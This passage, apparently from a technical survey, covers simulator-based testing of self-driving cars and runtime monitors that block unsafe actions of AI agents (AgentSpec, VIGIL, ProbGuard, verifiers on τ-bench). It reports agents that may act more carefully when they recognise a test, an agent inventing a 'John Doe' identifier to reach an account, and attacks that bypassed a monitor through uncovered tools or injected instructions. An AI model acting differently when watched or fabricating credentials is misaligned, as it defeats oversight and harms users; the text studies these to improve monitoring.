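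The paper is inconsistent about which driving system these figures belong to. According to its text, missed failures also outnumber false alarms, which would swap the 50 and the 165. The program that always outputs "pass" would then agree on 818 scenarios, still more than 785, so the conclusion is the same either way. The percentages for failures are imprecise because both simulators reported a failure in only about ten of the 592 scenarios. Comparisons of simulators should include all four counts, since the overall agreement doesn't show the ones that matter for safety.

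### Choosing a simulator for each test

Sorokin and colleagues use the paired runs to train a classifier that predicts, from settings such as speeds and distances, whether the two simulators will give the same pass-or-fail result. During the search, they run a scenario in the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise. They then check every failure found in the simple simulator by rerunning it in the detailed one.

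In the same amount of time, this search found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs in that simulator. Collecting the classifier's training data took extra time (7.4 hours for one driving system), which is worthwhile only if a team reuses the classifier. The classifier also accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers picked the simulator at random for each test, the search found nearly as many failures. The classifier improved on random choice by 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other.

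The method is much less suitable for showing that a car is safe. When the researchers took scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator during the search and reran a sample of them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking runs and 16% of the motorway runs failed. Missing some failures matters little when the search finds hundreds of others, but it makes a pass in the simple simulator weak evidence of safety.

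### When simulators agree and are wrong

MultiSim assumes that a failure in all three of its simulators reveals a true defect in the driving software. This is reasonable if the simulators' errors are unrelated. Suppose that half of all suspicious tests involve a real defect, and that each simulator reports a failure in 60% of the tests that involve one and 10% of the tests that don't. If the simulators' errors are independent, a test that fails in two of them has a 97% probability of involving a real defect (0.36 / 0.37).

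Simulators can share faults, though. If a fault shared by both causes half of the false failures, the probability falls to about 87%. The shared fault could be in a game engine, a table of tyre data or the file that describes the road. CARLA 0.9.15 runs on Unreal Engine 4 and the simulator LGSVL on Unity, so they do not share an engine. Two simulators can also leave out the same thing, such as a slight slope, and both show a dangerous test as safe.

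The opposite mistake is to dismiss a failure because it appears in only one simulator. With the same invented numbers and independent errors, 73% of such failures are real. Of the real defects, 36% appear in both simulators, 48% in only one and 16% in neither, so a team that investigates only shared failures would ignore more real defects than it finds.

When a failure appears in only one simulator, testers should therefore look for the cause. They can replay the car's recorded steering and braking in both simulators, as suggested earlier, to see whether the physics differ. If the car moves the same way in both, the cause is probably a difference in what the driving software detected or when its messages arrived. A simulator that gives the software exact positions cannot reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian, the kind of failure that caused a real collision in the next study.

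### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated tests from the LGSVL simulator on a track in California. In their Scenic program, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops, hesitates and walks on. The rule requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. They simulated 1,294 versions, of which 2% broke the rule, and chose seven for the track. There, they used a Lincoln saloon running Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

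| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Runs that broke the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, and surrounded by passing tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator's verdicts were clearly informative about the track results. If the two were unrelated and all the runs were independent, a split this uneven between failed and passed tests would occur less than 1% of the time. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five violations, it kept switching between yielding and overtaking. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

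Individual distances were much less reliable than verdicts. One test passed in simulation with a closest distance of 5.85 m, but on the track the car came within 1.94 m. In another test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs.

Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the actual timing from the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in space or time. Two paths that differ by 1 m at a single point, or by a constant delay of one second, have a distance of 1. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, and from each other by 1 to 4. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its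 connection to the simulator.

A guarantee would carry over from simulation to the track if the distance between simulated and real behaviour were small enough. If the real gap never differs from the simulated gap by more than half a metre, a car that keeps the gap rule in simulation with a robustness value above 0.5 also keeps it in reality. Deviations of 5 m or more would require margins too large for the guarantee to be useful, and the researchers conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support a guarantee.

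Accuracy is different from repeatability, as Chance and colleagues emphasise. A simulator can give the same result every time and still model the brakes incorrectly. The accuracy it needs depends on the rule. An error of 30 cm matters for the gap rule but hardly for the stove rule, where an error in the timing of the robot's movements could change the result. A team should therefore set the acceptable error for each rule before it sees how the simulator compares with reality, and should claim accuracy only for the kinds of scenario it has compared.

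### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

The track results do not show how often the car would break the rule in reality, because the researchers used simulated results to choose which tests to run on the track. If 2% of tests fail in simulation, those tests can add at most two percentage points to the real violation rate, while the other 98% would add almost five points if one in 20 of them failed in reality. Five track runs without a violation, on tests that were clearly safe in simulation, are too few to rule out that failure rate.

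A team that wants the real rate has to pick its track tests at random from the scenario. It can then use simulation to make a small number of real runs go further, with a standard statistical method called control variates. Suppose a car breaks the rule in 2% of 10,000 random simulated tests. The team takes 200 of those tests to the track, where the car breaks the rule in 4.5%. In simulation, the car broke the rule in 3% of the same 200, so this sample happens to be harder than average. The corrected estimate is

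4.5% − (3% − 2%) = 3.5%

How much this helps depends on the correlation r between simulated and real results. Multiplying the correction in brackets by the best coefficient instead of 1 reduces the variance to 1 − r² times its original value, given enough simulated runs. With r = 0.9, 19 real runs give as precise an estimate as 100 would without simulation, while r = 0.3 requires 91 real runs for the same precision.

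In the 23 track runs, r is about 0.6, so the method would save roughly a third of the real runs. The correlation could well be lower on randomly chosen tests, because the researchers deliberately picked tests at both extremes. In the table of 1,000 scenarios, the simple simulator's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.05 with the detailed simulator's, and the method would save almost nothing with a simulator that poor.

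Even a modest saving is valuable when real runs take a lot of time and labor. Setting up the pedestrian test took about eight people half a day, and another half-day was enough for only about 25 runs.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent based on a language model may also behave differently in simulation and reality because it may infer that it is in a test. Every customer might be called John Smith, for example, or the inbox might contain only emails about the task. The agent may then act more carefully than it would in real use. Repeating the test doesn't help, since the agent can recognise it every time. A second simulator may not help either if it looks equally artificial.

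One way to check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test is to run each task in two versions that differ only in the clues that it is a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 of 400 runs with artificial details and in 20 of 400 with realistic ones. That difference is too large to put down to chance, and the 1% rate from the artificial version would be a poor guide to real use. The clues must not affect the task itself, or the realistic version may be harder. If the rates are the same, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that the realistic version is hard to tell from real work.

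### What to record

Another team can reproduce a verdict only if it knows what produced it. The list below combines recommendations by Chance and colleagues for simulators with the needs of the other methods in this section:

- the rule with its assumptions, and the versions of the adapter and monitor
- the scenario's exact values, the random seeds, and the versions of the simulator, game engine and map
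- the physics time step, whether the simulator waits for the agent at each step, the hardware, and the load on the processor and graphics card
- the agent's version and settings, and for a tool-using agent, the results its tools returned
- the messages between the simulator and the agent's programs, with their times
- every actor's position at fixed intervals, with an identifier for each run
- the number of runs and violations, and any runs or parts of runs left out, with the reason.

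The other team can also use the counts to decide how many times to repeat the test. If the car broke the gap rule in 3 of 20 runs, a single rerun will probably show no violation even if the other team has reproduced everything correctly. At that rate, the chance of seeing no violation is 85% in one run but only 4% across 20 runs.

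## Predicting and blocking violations in operation

Tests cannot cover every situation, so it makes sense to keep the monitor running after release. The formula for the stove rule stays the same in a real kitchen as in the simulators. Only the adapter changes, because "the stove is on" now comes from a sensor instead of the simulator's data. Kekatos and colleagues likewise use one specification for simulated and live agents. Their monitor sits between the agent and its tools and reads only events, so it works the same way whatever produces the tool calls.

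Some decisions that can wait during testing also have to be made before operation. A tester can list a run with a broken sensor as "undecided" and look into it the next day, but before a robot works in a real kitchen, somebody has to decide what it will do if the sensor fails.

### Choosing a response

Suppose the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The monitor could respond in several ways:

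| Response | Effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | The monitor records the event and the robot leaves | Prevents nothing |
| Warn | The monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt | The agent may ignore it |
| Ask a person | The robot waits for the user's approval | The user may be away, or approve without reading |
| Replace the action | The robot turns the stove off first | The new action may ruin dinner |
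| Stop | The robot ends its task | The stove stays on |

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the agent stops. A software agent that stops before making a payment leaves the money where it was, but a robot that stops on the porch with the stove on will break the stove rule unless someone else steps in.

The monitor also needs a policy for doubtful cases. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a verifier that checks commands before an agent runs them, for example by testing whether the installed program supports the option in the command. When the evidence is unclear, the verifier can let the command through with a warning. Refusing every command would be safe but useless, so the paper sets a minimum level of safety and then allows as many correct actions as possible. It accepts some mistaken refusals because an agent can recover from them. This reasoning suits shell commands better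 than driving, where refusing a lane change could cause a crash.

### AgentSpec: rules on the next action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for the stove might look like this:

```
rule @lit_stove
trigger leave_kitchen
check stove_is_on
enforce invoke_action(turn_off_stove)
end
```

The trigger can be a planned action, a change in the environment or the end of a task. The check lists predicates that must all be true for the rule to apply. A rule can substitute an action, prompt the user, make the language model re-examine its plan, or stop the agent. The rule above needs no clock, but it is stricter than the stove rule, which allows absences of less than ten minutes.

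The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it prepared 422 programs in response. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two of the 25 risk categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent had not written the bug that the instruction asked for. Without those two categories the share is 91%, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category of side-channel flaws, which leak information indirectly. All the instructions were risky, so the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary coding.

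The rules prevented the household agent from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, it had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto approved objects such as houseplants, covered 96 hazardous tasks. The driving agent obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

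These results show that the language can express useful rules and that the software enforces them. They are weaker evidence that the rules would protect against unforeseen risks, because the researchers wrote rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks and took the driving rules from the project that supplied the scenarios.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household tasks, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so nearly all the tasks the rules stopped were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazardous ones. Some rules were too broad. Given a vague instruction about unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Other rules were too narrow, such as a speed limit for fog and rain that applied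 only in the fast lane.

Checking a rule took between one and three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for agents whose runs last 10 to 25 seconds.

### Rules on the whole history

AgentSpec's published rules mostly check the planned action and the current state. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that such rules would miss. An agent looking for moving objects in video from a car estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to mark the moving objects, and checks the format of the result. The policy requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent never does. Each call looks normal and the result passes the format check, but a bad estimate could make a pedestrian look like part of the background.

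The rule needs the history, and the past-time logic from earlier sections can express it:

G ∀x. (uses(x) → O validated(x))

Before each tool call, VIGIL uses a logic solver to test whether the recorded events are consistent with the policy. If they are not, the solver identifies the conflicting events, and VIGIL blocks the call. The operator can then undo earlier steps, have the agent make a new plan, or bring in a person. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and about one alarm in ten was false. It cannot detect a violation inside a script if the script's steps never appear as tool calls.

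Kekatos and colleagues tested how the lack of a history affects a monitor. They built a monitor in the style of AgentSpec that checked each call separately, and ran it on nine attacks and nine harmless runs of an agent that handles medical evacuations. It missed six attacks. It also refused calls in three harmless runs, because it had no record of who had authorised the release of a patient's data.

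To enforce the stove rule, a monitor needs a forecast as well as a complete history. Li and colleagues cite Schneider's result that a monitor that can only observe and halt can enforce only safety properties. The stove rule is a safety property, but the robot breaks it by standing on the porch while time passes, so the monitor has no action to block at the tenth minute. It has to intervene earlier.

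### ProbGuard: acting on a forecast

ProbGuard, the system by Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current state onwards. It works in five steps:

1. It reduces each state to a few predicates. For the stove rule these are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been out for ten minutes". The software discards impossible combinations.
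2. It counts how often each combination follows each other one in recorded runs.
3. It turns the counts into a Markov chain, after adding one to the count of every possible move, as TraceToChain does. If three moves were possible in the first section's example, the estimate would rise from 31/184 (16.85%) to 32/187 (17.11%).
4. It computes, for each combination, the probability of never reaching the unsafe one.
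5. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold. In one example, the agent plans to leave with the stove on, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. ProbGuard then adds a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the evidence. It can also halt the agent.

Computing the probabilities in advance cuts the delay in household tasks from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50.

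The researchers tested the forecasts on seven driving scenarios that end in a violation, using the driving system Apollo, and checked for false alarms on safe runs:

| Threshold | Shortest average warning in any scenario | Longest | False alarms on safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The best result without false alarms is a warning 15.84 seconds before a violation. At the same threshold, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. A forecast takes about 0.1 seconds to compute for a car, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead is too late to use. The 38.66-second figure is not good evidence that the monitor can predict violations, because at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe run. The driving test did not measure whether acting on the warnings would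 have prevented the violations.

The household test did measure the effect of intervening. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Monitor's response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept only 17.5% of completion. Halting every task at the first step would be even safer, so the reduction in unsafe behaviour means little without the completion rate. Warning below a threshold of 0.9 was both safer and more useful than halting below a threshold of 0.5.

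### What ProbGuard's guarantee assumes

ProbGuard proves that, with enough recorded runs, the chain's probability of staying safe is close to the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving chains need an impractically large number when the estimate includes the added counts. A simpler estimate without those counts needs 185 to 1,016 runs but has a weaker guarantee. A car keeps the same combination of predicates in more than 99.9% of steps, so a tiny error in the probability of a rare change between combinations can greatly change the forecast.

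The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results above. Even where it does apply, an error of 0.1 matters, because with a threshold of 0.9, a forecast of 0.95 would raise no alarm even though the true probability could be 0.85.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent's next state depends only on the current predicates. A robot that has already ignored two warnings may be more likely to ignore a third, but the predicates do not record warnings, and collecting more runs would not correct this.

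The third assumption is that the agent and its environment still behave as they did in the recorded runs. ProbGuard does not update its chain in operation. In the invented dinner chain from the section on proofs, the user calls the robot away with probability 0.25, and the robot gets through dinner safely with probability 0.9375. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises no alarm while the robot is in the kitchen. If the user starts calling twice as often, the true probability falls to 0.83, but the monitor still computes 0.9375. A new language model, a new prompt or a different house can also make the computed probability wrong, and so can the warnings themselves if the recorded runs contained none.

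A team should therefore record new runs after any such change and relearn the chain. It can also keep counting the robot's moves in operation. If the robot leaves the kitchen in half the cases instead of the expected quarter, the forecast is out of date.

### Checking three things before an action takes effect

Kekatos and colleagues try out each tool call on a copy of their model of the world and let the real call go ahead only if the result passes three checks:

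- The spatial check looks at where things are and where they could go. For example, opening a data channel might allow a patient's record to reach a partner who may not have it.
- The temporal check looks for required approvals and missed deadlines.
- The text check searches free text for content that the official labels do not mention.

Some violations need all three. In one example, a helicopter flies under a protective medical marking, someone adds cargo whose description mentions ammunition, and the helicopter is about to cross the front line. The marking, the cargo and the crossing are each lawful alone, but the combination is not.

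In the test with nine attacks, seven succeeded against each check alone and three succeeded against the best pair. All three checks together stopped every attack and refused none of the harmless runs, provided that the monitor also blocked suspected violations. The researchers designed the attacks themselves, so other attackers might do better. The text check is only a list of keywords, which an attacker can avoid by rephrasing.

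They then measured how blocking affects an agent that can change its plan. The agent was a simple program that had to deliver a patient's record. It did not know the rules on sharing records and always tried the fastest medical facility first. After a refusal, it read the reason, then tried another facility or requested the missing approval.

| 400 simulated episodes | Without blocking | With blocking |
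| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Record delivered | 100% | 85.0% |
| Record delivered without a violation | 23.0% | 85.0% |

In 308 episodes, the monitor refused at least one call, and the agent still made a permitted delivery in 248 of them. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so failing was the correct outcome. The refusals typically added two tool calls and one round of planning.

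A small test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, supports the same conclusion with much less certainty. With malicious instructions in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without blocking and in none of 12 with it. One drawback of blocking was that the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode even when there was no attack.

The most serious failures came from tools that the monitor did not fully cover. Three of the five tools that could place a record bypassed the spatial check, so an attacker who could not send a record to a forbidden computer could copy it there with another tool. The researchers fixed this and added a test that tries to place a record somewhere forbidden with each of the five tools and passes only if every attempt is refused. The stove needs a similar test, because a rule triggered by "leave_kitchen" does not take effect if the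 robot reaches the porch with "go_to_position" instead.

### Does blocking lead to safe results?

The main objection to blocking is that a blocked agent may fail at its task or complete it in some other unsafe way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 episodes of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

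Each model ran in three set-ups. In the first, it called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. In the third, the verifier's prompt also contained the company's rules. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, which happened in only 28 episodes.

The result that Dantas and colleagues call the most consequential in their review is that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The 94.1% comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The low completion figures also look different next to those for the agents without a verifier:

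| Model and domain | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct and safe, verifier with rules | All correct, no verifier | All correct, verifier with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures, but the verifier did not raise them much either.

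The verifier's instructions explain part of this failure. The most common violation was inventing an identifier, which GPT-OSS-20B did in 93.7% of its retail episodes. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got access to an account. The verifier's prompt told it to approve all identity lookups, so it would have approved this one. The 94.1% figure presumably excludes such cases. Sah and colleagues propose using code to check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, much like the rule about known payees in an earlier section.

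They also conclude that agents rarely recover after a rejection. But episodes with rejections and no other errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. The models failed at most tasks whether or not the verifier intervened, and stronger models may respond differently. Token use was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high, though the planner accounted for some of the increase.

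Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the finding and rated its certainty as Very Low. They summarize it as showing that enforcement reduces safe completion, but safe completion did not fall in the original data. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safe task completion. On one, which did not test blocking, the best agent both completed the task and obeyed every safety rule less than 40% of the time. On the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

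The clearest counterexample in their review is Agent-C, which also handles retail and airline tasks. It checks the rules while the model is writing a tool call and steers it to a permitted call instead of rejecting the finished one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. This result and the evacuation experiment suggest that blocking works best when the agent gets a permitted alternative or an explanation it can use to find one. Neither result shows how often that will be possible elsewhere, so a team should measure how often its agent completes tasks safely with and without the monitor, not just count blocked actions.
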